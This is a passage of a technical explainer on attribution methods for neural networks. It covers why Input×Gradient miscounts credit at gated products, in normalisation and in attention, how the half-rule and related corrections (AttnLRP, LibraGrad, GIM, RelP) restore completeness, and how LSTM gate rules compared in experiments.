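| SiLU (SwiGLU) | $2 + z(1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(z))$ | 0.24 | 2 | 2.24 |
| GELU (GeGLU) | $2 + z\,\varphi(z)/\Phi(z)$ | −2.75 | 2 | 2.11 |
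| Sigmoid (original GLU) | $1 + z(1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(z))$ | −0.76 | 1 | 1.24 |

A bilinear layer needs no identity rule, and its factor is always two. A ReLU gate also gives exactly two when it is on, and when it is off both the output and the scores are zero. Arora and colleagues point to work by Pearce and colleagues on replacing ordinary feed-forward layers with bilinear ones to make models easier to interpret.

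GELU is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Gemma uses GELU gates, and so does T5-v1.1, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. GELU approaches zero faster than SiLU on the negative side, so its ratio moves away from two faster, reaching −14.9 at $z = -4$. The gated output there is also far smaller than with SiLU, about −0.0001 times the up branch. The identity rule works the same way, freezing $\Phi(z)$ instead of the sigmoid, and restores a factor of exactly two.

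Some models change the shape of SiLU. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) adjusts the gate's sharpness $\kappa$ to the confidence of the routing in models that send each token to a few of many feed-forward layers. The gate becomes $z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\kappa z)$, and the ratio becomes $2 + \kappa z(1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(\kappa z))$. These ratios match the SwiGLU table with the $z$ values in its first column divided by $\kappa$, so at $\kappa = 2$ the mass vanishes at $z = -1.11$. In the clamped SwiGLU of DeepSeek-V4, a branch held at its limit has zero slope and gets no credit. For an open neuron, the ratio drops to about 1 if one branch is at its limit and to zero if both are.

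The sigmoid gate of the original GLU needs a different treatment because a sigmoid is one half at $z = 0$, so the ratio $g(z)/z$ in the identity rule grows without limit near zero. Freezing the whole gate instead leaves only the linear up branch, and the total attribution then exactly equals the output. Halving the gradient as well would reduce that total to half the output.

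## If every score is doubled, why does the ranking change in a deep model?

Doubling every score would leave the ranking unchanged, but in a transformer the scores aren't all doubled equally. A token influences the output along many paths, and the gradient doubles the credit each time a path passes through a gated product. Credit that passes through several products can therefore count four times, eight times or more, while credit that bypasses them counts only once, and this can change the ranking. Normalisation layers add a second distortion by cancelling almost all of the attribution, so the doubling doesn't show up in the total.

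### Paths through different numbers of products

If every input reached the output through exactly one gated product with linear branches, each Input×Gradient score would be twice the half-rule score, and the rankings would match. But a transformer layer doesn't replace a token's vector. It adds its output to that vector, an arrangement known as a residual connection. The vector that accumulates these additions is the residual stream. If $S$ is a gated layer, the stream after it is

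$$y = x + S(x)$$

Adding complete functions preserves completeness, so the addition does not introduce the error. But the slopes of the two terms add, so any error in $S$ carries over unchanged into the total. The total therefore counts credit through the gated layer twice and credit through the residual connection only once.

The smallest example is $f = A + B^2$, where $A$ reaches the output directly and $B$ feeds both branches of a gated neuron. With $A = 1.5$ and $B = 1$, the output is 2.5.

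| | $A$ | $B$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output if set to zero | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Input×Gradient, rescaled to sum to 2.5 | 1.07 | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| Half-rule | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Removing $A$ changes the output more than removing $B$ does, but Input×Gradient ranks $B$ first. Rescaling the finished scores corrects their total but not their ranking, because it divides both scores by the same number. The half-rule corrects both because it applies only to the product, during the backward pass. This ranking error occurs whenever $A$ lies between $B^2$ and $2B^2$.

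The gradient's ranking, like its total, is right for small changes. Cutting $A$ by 10% lowers the output by 0.15, and cutting $B$ by 10% lowers it by 0.19, so $B$ matters more at that scale. The effects are equal at a 50% cut, and $A$ matters more for larger cuts.

The half-rule can also introduce a ranking error. Take $f = A + BC$ with $A = 1.5$, $B = 2$ and $C = 1$, where the two branches, $B$ and $C$, carry different quantities. Removing $A$ alone lowers $f$ by 1.5, and removing either $B$ or $C$ alone lowers it by 2. Input×Gradient gives exactly these scores, but the half-rule gives 1.5, 1 and 1, which wrongly ranks $A$ first. The half-rule therefore helps the ranking when both branches depend on the same component, but can hurt it when they depend on different ones.

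### Several products in a row

If one gated neuron feeds another, $B$ becomes $B^2$ and then $B^4$. After $k$ successive products, the output is $B^{2^k}$, and by Euler's theorem the Input×Gradient score of $B$ is $2^k$ times the output's value. A single product with $k$ factors would only multiply the score by $k$. At $B = 1$, removing $B$ still lowers the output by 1, but the score is 8 after three successive products and 1,024 after ten.

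In a model with residual connections, the stream can pass through or around each gated layer, so all of these weights occur at once. Consider a stream with a single entry $x$ and two layers, each of which adds the square of its input. Starting from $x = 1$, the first layer gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the second gives 2 + 4 = 6. The credit divides among four paths:

| Path | Products on the path | Half-rule | Input×Gradient |
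|---|---|---|---|
| Around both layers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Through the first layer only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Through the second layer only | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Through both layers | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Sum | | 6 | 15 |

The half-rule total equals the output. The Input×Gradient total is 2.5 times too large, which is not a power of two because it averages over paths with different weights. The same relation holds for every input $i$ of a deeper model. If $A_i^{(k)}$ is the half-rule credit that reaches the input along paths with $k$ gated layers, then

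$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k 2^k A_i^{(k)}$$

The chain rule multiplies slopes along each path, so the half-rule halves a path's contribution once for every gated layer on it. Two tokens with equal half-rule scores can therefore get very different Input×Gradient scores if their contributions pass through different numbers of gated layers.

A score can even change sign. Suppose a token adds 3 to a logit directly and subtracts 2 through a gated layer with linear branches. Removing the token lowers the logit by 1, but its Input×Gradient score is 3 − 4 = −1 because the gated contribution is doubled.

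The weighting also affects comparisons between components at different depths. A neuron in the last layer has no gated layer after it, so its credit counts once. A neuron in the first layer can also affect the output through later gated layers, and the ordinary gradient inflates the credit that passes through them. In a model with 32 gated layers, some of that credit can be multiplied by up to $2^{31}$, about two billion. But the longest paths may carry very little credit, so we can't tell from the formula alone how much the weighting distorts a trained model's ranking.

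### Why attribution vanishes in normalisation

So far the examples have left out normalisation, which keeps the size of the stream under control. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, which Llama uses, skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. A learned scale for each entry usually follows, but it is linear and doesn't affect the argument.

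Division does the opposite of multiplication to the attribution mass. Mehri and colleagues prove that if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are complete, the scores for their quotient add up to exactly zero:

$$\frac{f_1}{f_2} - \frac{f_1}{f_2^2}\,f_2 = 0$$

The first term is the credit through the numerator and the second is the credit through the denominator. For 6 ÷ 2, the numerator gets 3 and the denominator gets −3, so the total is 0. Euler's theorem gives the same total when there are no biases, because doubling the input doubles both the numerator and the denominator and leaves the quotient unchanged, which means the quotient has degree 0.

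LayerNorm needs a separate proof because $\varepsilon$ makes its denominator incomplete. Mehri and colleagues show that the mass still tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, had already derived the fraction that survives:

$$\frac{\text{attribution mass before LayerNorm}}{\text{attribution mass after LayerNorm}} = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$$

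With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, only about 0.001% remains. Ali and colleagues call this "relevance collapse". For RMSNorm, the calculation is the same but uses the mean square instead of the variance.

A total near zero doesn't mean that every score is near zero. Up to a constant, RMSNorm divides a vector by its length. Take the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5, and explain the first entry of the normalised vector, 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6:

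| | First entry | Second entry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Input×Gradient with the divisor frozen | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fall in output if set to zero alone | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The middle row uses the normalisation freeze, which treats the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. Only the numerator receives attribution, and because it is linear, the total attribution is correct. The freeze takes one `detach()` call per normalisation layer, as Ali and colleagues point out, and slightly reduces the computation in the backward pass.

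The freeze can hide an entry's effect, as the last row of the table shows. Removing the second entry shortens the vector and raises the output from 0.6 to 1, yet that entry's frozen score is zero. The ordinary gradient estimates this effect fairly well but underestimates the effect of the first entry.

Edin and colleagues defend freezing the divisor because of its effect on the residual stream, which is a sum of many components' outputs. Removing one component usually shrinks the divisor, which makes the others grow and partly compensates for the loss. The ordinary gradient includes this compensation and so underestimates the component's contribution. The frozen gradient measures the contribution before the rescaling. The frozen gradient seems better for dividing up an output, but it can disagree with an activation patching experiment, which includes the rescaling.

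Integrated Gradients avoids the problem in theory because it is complete, but in practice it replaces the integral with a finite sum. Mehri and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of steps, this sum also tends to zero on LayerNorm when the baseline is zero. This happens because LayerNorm's output jumps almost immediately to its final value as the input grows from zero, and then stays there.

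With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, about 99% of the rise happens before the first of 50 equal steps, and the 50-step sum recovers only about 3% of the output (a calculation from their formula). Across seven image models, Integrated Gradients had an average completeness error of 6.2, not much better than 8.3 for Input×Gradient.

### Why freezing the divisor reveals the doubling

Models such as Llama normalise the stream before each SwiGLU layer and add the result to the unnormalised stream:

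$$y = x + S(N(x))$$

The following result for this block is derived from the propositions above and is not a published result. Assume that $\varepsilon$ is negligible and that the gate is linear or uses the identity rule. The attribution mass of the gated layer with respect to the normalised vector $N(x)$ is $2S$, as before. But scaling $x$ doesn't change $N(x)$, so it doesn't change $S(N(x))$, and the mass with respect to the residual stream $x$ is therefore zero.

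Suppose that the block's output goes straight into a linear map that gives the logit. The stream contributes 3 directly and the gated layer contributes 2, so the logit is 5. The attribution mass then depends on which corrections we apply:

| Backward pass | Through the residual connection | Through the gated layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Half-rule only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
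| Normalisation freeze only | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The attribution is complete only when the half-rule and the freeze are combined. The half-rule alone doesn't change the total, because half of zero is zero, and the freeze alone turns an undercount of 2 into an overcount of 2. In a deep model, the freeze without the half-rule can make the total much worse, because the weights of $2^k$ then appear in full.

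This may help to explain why Edin and colleagues report considerably larger gains in faithfulness from combining the freeze with halving than from either alone, and why the freeze alone lowered faithfulness in some of their tests. But the derivation matches their experiments only loosely, because their faithfulness tests depend on the order of the scores, not on the total, and they also halve the gradient inside attention. Halving alone often helped in their tests too, even though it leaves this block's total unchanged. This is possible because the individual scores through the gated layer are nonzero even though they sum to zero, so halving them can still change the ranking.

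Language models usually normalise the residual stream once more before computing the logits, so the ordinary attribution mass with respect to the final stream is close to zero however large the logit is. The mass with respect to the token embeddings can be far from zero, because scaling only the embeddings changes their size relative to everything the layers add later. A whole model's total can therefore be badly wrong without being near zero or near a multiple of the output.

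### Products inside attention

Attention contains two more products. The first multiplies a query from one token by keys from the tokens that token can attend to, and a softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The second multiplies these weights by value vectors. Queries, keys and values all come from the residual stream, so the stream's gradient attribution includes a contribution through each of them.

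Researchers described the loss of conservation in attention before they studied it in gated feed-forward layers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, compared how relevance propagates when a network adds two sets of activations and when it multiplies them as matrices. Addition conserves the total, but a matrix product gives each matrix the full relevance, which doubles the total. Their method rescales the two shares to restore the total. For a matrix product, this means halving each share, since the two are equal.

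Chefer and colleagues also noticed that addition can conserve the total and still give extreme scores. If the stream carries 1,000 and a layer adds −999, the output is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. Their rescaling brings both scores to about 0.5. That avoids the numerical problem, but it hides that the layer reduced the output.

Ali and colleagues analysed the whole attention operation, including the softmax, and found an error that isn't a simple factor of two. Write $y_j$ for the attention output at position $j$, $x$ for the vectors it attends to and $q_j$ for their match scores with position $j$. If $x$ and $q_j$ both average to zero under the attention weights, the mass at the inputs exceeds the mass at the outputs by

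$$2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_j, x)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The covariance measures whether tokens with high match scores tend to have different vectors from other tokens. It is unlikely to be zero, because the match scores are computed from those vectors. The term appears twice, once from the queries and once from the keys. The excess can be positive or negative, so attention can increase or reduce the total.

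To restore conservation, Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights as constants, which makes attention linear in the values. They compared attribution totals with model outputs for two classifiers, one of film reviews and one of handwritten digits. For the digits, the ordinary Input×Gradient totals were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. When they held both the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisors constant, the totals followed the outputs much more closely in both models, with small gaps that they put down to biases.

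Treating attention weights as constants gives no credit to queries and keys, so the scores omit why a head attended to one token instead of another. Edin and colleagues object that this may discard crucial information, and they keep those paths, with a scaling factor at each product. But they show that the softmax can reduce the credit to zero before any scaling factor applies. If two tokens have attention weights of 0.5 each and identical values, changing either match score only moves weight between them, so the output stays the same and both gradients are zero. Yet lowering both scores together would shift attention to other tokens and change the output.

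## Why do most corrections halve each branch's gradient?

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) divides the gradient by two at every product of two branches, which keeps queries and keys in the attribution. Four other methods from 2024 and 2025 do the same at gated products. Many other weights also give the correct total, as completeness requires, but one half is the weight that treats both branches alike and compares each of them with zero. It works less well when an experiment replaces an activation with one from a similar prompt.

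### Any weights that add up to one

The half-rule is a special case of a theorem about LibraGrad. Mehri and colleagues multiply the gradient through the gate branch by a number $a$ and the gradient through the up branch by a number $b$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \;\longrightarrow\; a\,u\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} + b\,g\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}$$

If both branches are complete, the credit through each one sums to the full output $f$ before weighting. Weighting the branches by $a$ and $b$ gives a total of $(a+b)f$, which equals the output when $a + b = 1$. The ordinary gradient has $a = b = 1$, so its total is $2f$. Bias terms get the same two weights.

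This leaves a lot of freedom. In the neuron with two inputs, a gate value of 3 and an up value of 5, the credit through the gate branch was 20 for $x_1$ and −5 for $x_2$. Through the up branch it was 6 and 9. Different weights combine these numbers as follows:

| $a$ (gate) | $b$ (up) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| ½ | ½ | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | −5 | 15 |
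| 2 | −1 | 34 | −19 | 15 |

If $a$ is below about 0.11, $x_2$ ranks first, and otherwise $x_1$ does. The theorem even allows the negative up-branch weight in the last row, which looks absurd but still satisfies completeness.

Mehri and colleagues choose one half for SwiGLU to balance the gradient between the branches. They prefer to keep both branches when both are complete, because this preserves information from each, but they don't argue that 0.5 is better than a nearby value such as 0.4. In attention they put all the weight on the values, and so does *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image transformers.

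### One rule in five methods

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) state the rule for any number of factors in *AttnLRP*. If $N$ quantities are multiplied element by element, each receives $1/N$ of the relevance. They call this the uniform rule, and they needed it for attention because they wanted relevance to reach the queries and keys, which the method of Ali and colleagues leaves out.

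Attention multiplies matrices, so each output entry is a sum of many products. Achtibat and colleagues first divide the relevance among these products in proportion to their values and then halve each share. With attention weights $A_{ji}$, values $V_{ip}$ and outputs $O_{jp}$, an attention weight receives

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \epsilon}\,R_{jp}$$

The 2 in the denominator applies the half-rule. Suppose an output of 4 is the sum of 0.5 × 6 and 0.5 × 2. Its relevance of 4 splits into 3 for the first product and 1 for the second. Half of each share then goes to the attention weight and half to the value, so the weights get 1.5 and 0.5, the values get the same amounts, and the total is still 4.

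In MambaLRP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues apply the rule to Mamba's SiLU gate. They considered freezing one of the two factors, which would also give the right total, but argue that halving better preserves the gradient's direction. In the table above, the halved scores of 13 and 2 are in the same proportion as the ordinary scores of 26 and 4, whereas putting all the weight on one branch changes the proportion and can change the sign. But the gradient's direction is right for small changes and not necessarily for dividing up the output, so this argument may not hold.

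The five methods agree on gated products but differ on attention:

| Method | Name of the rule | Treatment of attention |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | Uniform rule | Halves both products |
| LibraGrad | None (part of "Libra Self-Gating") | Freezes the attention weights |
| MambaLRP | None | Mamba has no attention; freezes the state-update parameters |
| RelP | Half-rule | Freezes the attention weights |
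| GIM | Gradient normalisation | Halves both products |

In PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, the rule needs one extra line:

```python
y = gate * up
y = 0.5 * y + 0.5 * y.detach()
```

The `detach()` call returns the same numbers but blocks the gradient. In the forward pass, the two halves add up to the original product, so the model's output doesn't change. In the backward pass, only one half carries a gradient, so each branch gets half its usual gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give this formula in MambaLRP and repeat it in RelP. Mehri and colleagues instead define an operator that computes one function in the forward pass and uses another function's derivative in the backward pass. Edin and colleagues divide the gradient directly. All of these methods have the same effect at the product, and none requires another pass through the model.

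Unequal weights are almost as easy to program. The line `y = a * gate * up.detach() + (1 - a) * gate.detach() * up` also leaves the forward pass unchanged, and with `a = 0.5` it gives the same gradients as the code above.

The position of the extra line matters when scoring neurons. A neuron's score isn't doubled in its own layer, so it has to use the gradient at the second `y`, which is twice as large as the gradient at the first.

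### Two products in attention

Attention contains two products in a row, so the half-rule applies twice on some paths. The backward pass reaches the products in reverse order, with the softmax in between:

1. At the product of weights and values, the values get one half of the signal and the attention weights get the other half.
2. The softmax passes the halved signal on. Its derivative multiplies whatever arrives, so the factor of one half remains.
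3. At the product of queries and keys, each gets half of that half, or one quarter.

PyHealth, a Python library for machine learning on health data, includes its own version of GIM, with an explanation of this arithmetic in the source code. The fractions depend on treating attention as two products. If it were treated as a single three-way product, the uniform rule would give each factor a third.

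The attribution doesn't necessarily add up to the output, even though one half and two quarters add up to one, because relevance can be lost in the softmax between the two products. Arras and colleagues point out that AttnLRP uses Input×Gradient for the softmax and so doesn't conserve relevance there. They consider this justified because a softmax has a positive output even when all its inputs are zero, which is comparable to a bias. The loss can be large. For match scores of 2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, but the Input×Gradient scores for the larger weight add up to only 0.21. Queries and keys can therefore receive much less than a quarter each.

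### What the released GIM software documents

Edin and colleagues list three places to divide the gradient by two: the product of attention weights and values, the product of queries and keys, and the gate product in the feed-forward layer. Their pseudocode has a separate step for the gate product, which matters for their experiments because the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models they use all have gated feed-forward layers.

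The documentation of the released software doesn't mention it. The *GIM* page for version 0.1.4 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists scales of 0.25 each for queries and keys and 0.5 for values. It also lists options for the normalisation freeze and the softmax temperature, but none for the feed-forward layer. The quick-start example uses GPT-2, which has no gated layers.

PyHealth's source code describes the scaling function in the original GIM code as dividing keys and queries by four and values by two, which matches the package's options. The source code also mentions the third product, but PyHealth deliberately leaves it out because its feed-forward layers have no gate. This doesn't establish whether the released package halves the gate product in a SwiGLU model, since the package could do so without offering an option for it.

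Users of Llama or Qwen have reason to check whether the package halves the gate product. It freezes the normalisation divisors by default, and doing that without halving the gate product lets the credit double at every gated layer on a path. To find out, they can set the three attention scales and the softmax temperature to 1, turn off the normalisation freeze, and compare the resulting gradient with the ordinary one on a SwiGLU model. If the two are identical, the package doesn't halve the gate product.

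### Where the one half comes from

The simplest argument for halving is symmetry. If both branches are linear, swapping the matrices $W_G$ and $W_U$ doesn't change the layer's output for any input. A rule that gave the gate branch 70% of the credit would explain the same function in two different ways, depending on which matrix is called the gate. If the two shares are fixed and add up to one, only an even split gives the same scores after a swap. Splitting credit by the size of each branch has a similar problem, because doubling a neuron's gate weights and halving its up weights in the same layer changes the split but not the output.

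This argument is weaker for SwiGLU, where only the multiplication is symmetric. Swapping the matrices changes which branch passes through SiLU and therefore changes the function.

The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff, leads to the same answer. The players join one at a time in every possible order, and each player's share is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins. Here the players are the gate branch and the up branch, the payoff is their product, and an absent branch has the value zero. With a gate value of 3 and an up value of 5:

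| Order | Added by the gate branch | Added by the up branch |
|---|---|---|
| Gate first, then up | 0 | 15 |
| Up first, then gate | 15 | 0 |
| Average | 7.5 | 7.5 |

In general, each branch gets $\tfrac{1}{2}gu$. With $N$ factors, the product stays at zero until the last one changes from zero to its actual value. Each factor is last in $1/N$ of the orders, so each gets $1/N$ of the product. Achtibat and colleagues derive this uniform rule from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero.

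The result also holds for individual inputs, at least for linear branches without biases. In the example neuron, $x_1$ alone produces 8, $x_2$ alone produces −3, and together they produce 15. Depending on the order, $x_1$ adds 8 or 18, for an average of 13, and $x_2$ adds −3 or 7, for an average of 2. These averages equal the half-rule scores because the expanded product contains only squared terms and cross terms, and both methods divide each cross term equally between its two inputs.

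With SiLU on the gate branch, the identity rule followed by halving no longer matches the Shapley values exactly. It gives 12.38 and 1.91 for the two inputs, whereas their Shapley values are 11.48 and 2.81. Both pairs add to the output of 14.29.

Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives one half, as Hesse and colleagues' result for functions of degree 2 implies. Both branches grow from zero at the same rate along its straight path, so each branch's growth is multiplied, on average, by half of the other's final value. If the gate branch instead reached its full value before the up branch started to grow, the product would stay at zero until then, and the up branch would get all the credit. The Shapley value averages the credit over this path and its reverse, which gives each branch half, the same as the straight path.

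Achtibat and colleagues also derive the rule from a Taylor expansion, which replaces the product with its tangent at the current values. The tangent has a term of $gu$ for each branch and a constant of $-gu$, which brings the total back to $gu$. Dividing the constant equally between the branches leaves each with $gu - \tfrac{1}{2}gu = \tfrac{1}{2}gu$. This derivation adds little independent support for the rule, because dividing the constant equally already assumes the symmetry that the rule depends on.

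Edin and colleagues overstate the result when they write that Achtibat and colleagues proved this approach optimal. The proposition shows that particular ways of dividing a product give each factor an equal share, but it doesn't establish that equal shares best predict the effects of intervening on the model.

### When the reference value is not zero

The Shapley and Integrated Gradients arguments compare each branch with zero, but RelP and GIM apply their halved gradients to the difference between two prompts, as attribution patching does. To score tokens, Edin and colleagues use the embedding of a space character as the reference.

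The one half changes if the reference isn't zero. The following is a derivation from the definitions above, not a published result. Let $g_0$ and $u_0$ be the values of the branches on the other prompt. If the gate branch changes first, the product changes by $(g-g_0)u_0$, and if it changes second, by $(g-g_0)u$. The average of these, and the corresponding average for the up branch, are the Shapley shares:

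$$\text{gate: }\tfrac{1}{2}(g-g_0)(u+u_0), \qquad \text{up: }\tfrac{1}{2}(u-u_0)(g+g_0)$$

The two branches' shares add up to $gu - g_0u_0$, the true change in the product. Integrated Gradients along a straight line from $(g_0, u_0)$ to $(g, u)$ gives the same shares, because the average value of the up branch there is $\tfrac{1}{2}(u+u_0)$. When $g_0 = u_0 = 0$, each share is again $\tfrac{1}{2}gu$.

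For example, suppose the gate value is 3 and the up value is 5 on one prompt, and they are 1 and 4 on the other. The products are 15 and 4, a difference of 11.

| Estimate | Gate branch | Up branch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley shares | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Ordinary gradient | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Half-rule | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

The ordinary gradient is too high by 2, and the half-rule is too low by 4.5. In this example, the correct factor is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + u_0/u) = 0.9$ for the gradient through the gate branch and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + g_0/g) \approx 0.67$ for the gradient through the up branch. Both factors are one half if the reference values are zero and approach one as the two prompts become more alike. When the values are very similar, the ordinary gradient is therefore nearly right and the half-rule misses almost half of the change.

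If both branches lose the same fraction $t$ of their value, for $t$ between 0 and 1, halving is more accurate than the ordinary gradient only when $t$ is greater than 1/2. The ordinary gradient has an error of $t^2f$, and the half-rule has an error of $t(1-t)f$. If only one branch changes, the ordinary gradient is exact, since the product is linear in each branch separately, and the half-rule captures only half of the effect. This happens, for example, when a neuron's gate value drops to zero while its up value stays the same.

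This is a concern for pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", which share most of their words, so many neurons probably have similar values on both. An early component's effect may pass through several gated layers. If the values in those layers are similar on both prompts, the half-rule halves a nearly correct estimate at each layer, leaving about an eighth of it after three. Effects that bypass those layers keep their full size, so the half-rule can rank early components too low. When the right reference is zero, the ordinary gradient instead ranks them too high.

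How often this happens in trained models depends on how much a typical neuron's two branches change between prompts, and small differences in wording can still switch some neurons on or off. RelP and GIM also did better than ordinary attribution patching in many of the tests in their papers. A calculation for a single product can't explain those results, because both methods also correct several other operations.

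Attribution patching could use a different correction based on the derivation. It already runs the model on both prompts, so $g_0$ and $u_0$ are available without extra computation. The backward pass could replace $u$ with the average of the two up values and $g$ with the average of the two gate values. This would be exact for a single product with linear branches. It's unclear how much it would help in a deep model, because the gradient arriving from later layers would still come from only one prompt unless those layers had a similar correction.

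Biases can also make the reference nonzero. In the earlier example, the branches are $4x$ and $5x + 5$, and the output at $x = 3$ is 240. Setting $x$ to zero reduces the output to 0, but the bias keeps the up branch at 5. The half-rule gives $x$ a score of 210 and the bias a score of 30. These sum to the output, but the score of $x$ is 30 less than the effect of removing it.

The same formulas apply when one removes a single component of the residual stream. Suppose an attention head supplies 2 of the gate's value of 3 and 1 of the up branch's value of 5. Removing it leaves 1 and 4, so the product again falls by 11, while the ordinary estimate is 13 and the halved estimate is 6.5. Edin and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that dividing by two is too coarse for a single component because it may contribute more to one factor than to the other.

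But the problem remains when the contributions are even. Suppose ten components each supply a tenth of both branches. Removing any one of them is the 10% cut from before, which lowers the output by $0.19f$. The ordinary estimate is $0.20f$ and the half-rule's is only $0.10f$, so the half-rule is much worse at predicting the effect of a single removal. However, the halved estimates add up to $f$ over all ten components, while the ordinary ones add up to $2f$.

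## When should one branch receive more of the credit?

One branch should receive more of the credit if it accounts for more of the change that the attribution is meant to explain. Researchers first faced this choice in LSTMs, an older type of network whose gates are sigmoids, where giving all the credit to the non-gate factor worked much better than splitting it equally. The arguments for that rule mostly fail for SwiGLU, and when Jantsch and colleagues varied the weights in a SwiGLU model, giving all the credit to the up branch scored worst.

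### Four rules for LSTM gates

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory $c_t$:

$$c_t = i_t\odot s_t + f_t\odot c_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The signal $s_t$ is the new content, which a tanh function squashes to between −1 and 1. The gates $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ are sigmoids, and they control how much the network writes to memory, keeps there and reads out. Each gate multiplies something, so LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance at a product. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compared four. The last two columns give the shares for a gate $g$ of 0.8 and a signal $s$ of −0.6:

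| Rule | Gate's share | Signal's share | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Proportional | $g/(g+s)$ | $s/(g+s)$ | 400% | −300% |
| Absolute | $\lvert g\rvert/(\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert)$ | $\lvert s\rvert/(\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert)$ | 57% | 43% |
| Half | ½ | ½ | 50% | 50% |

All four rules conserve relevance. The proportional rule splits relevance between the gate and the signal as if they were added rather than multiplied, so their shares become extremely large when the two values add up to nearly zero.

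Arras and colleagues give two reasons to prefer signal-take-all. One is the purpose of the design: LSTM gates are there to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. The other is mathematical and uses deep Taylor decomposition, which looks for a nearby point where the relevance is zero (a root) and approximates the relevance by a straight line from there. Each variable's term in that approximation is its share. For a gate with input $z_g$ and a signal with input $z_s$, they model the relevance as

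$$\hat{R}(z_g, z_s) = c\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z_g)\cdot\tanh(z_s)$$

where $c$ is a constant. A sigmoid is never zero, so the relevance can only be zero if $z_s = 0$. The nearest root is therefore $(z_g, 0)$, which has the same gate input as the actual point. Moving from the root to the actual point changes only the signal, and the gate's term is zero.

The signal's term isn't quite right either. With $c = 1$, $z_g = 1$ and $z_s = 2$, the relevance is 0.70, but the straight-line approximation gives 1.46 because tanh flattens out. If the signal is linear instead, its term equals the whole relevance.

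This argument depends on the choice of reference, as the case for halving did. The Shapley shares gave each branch half because an absent branch counted as zero, but a sigmoid gate can't be zero. If the reference keeps the gate at its current value and sets only the signal to zero, the same formulas give the signal all the credit. The gate's reference could also be its value at zero input, 0.5, and a gate of 0.9 would then get 22% of the credit.

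### Arithmetic and film reviews

To test the rules, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs on problems where the right attribution is known. Each network reads a list of numbers, two of which are in a separate input channel, and has to add those two or subtract the second from the first. They trained 50 networks for each task, each with one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters, on lists of 4 to 10 numbers, then computed attributions on 2,500 lists of 13 or 14. The attribution for each of the two numbers should rise and fall with that number, with the sign reversed for the one that is subtracted, and the other positions should get zero.

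Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) report the same arithmetic tests in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, along with a summary score for film reviews. For the reviews, they ran an existing LSTM, which sorts sentences into five classes from very negative to very positive, on 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words. They removed up to three words from each correctly classified sentence, starting with the highest-scoring word, and measured the loss of accuracy. On their scale, removing random words scores 0, and removing the words whose individual deletion most lowers the predicted probability scores 100.

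| Rule | Addition: correlation with first, second number | Subtraction: correlation with first, second number | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.99 | 97 |
| Proportional | 0.01, 0.10 | 0.03, −0.08 | 15 |
| Absolute | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.01, −0.23 | −1 |
| Half | 0.29, 0.51 | 0.08, −0.29 | −3 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, −0.99 | 66 |

Signal-take-all clearly outperforms the half-rule, which is no better than chance on the reviews. On addition, the half-rule puts only 54% of its relevance on the two numbers that matter. Signal-take-all also did better on sentences that the model had misclassified. When Arras and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring words from these sentences to see whether accuracy would rise, signal-take-all scored 49 and the half-rule 3.

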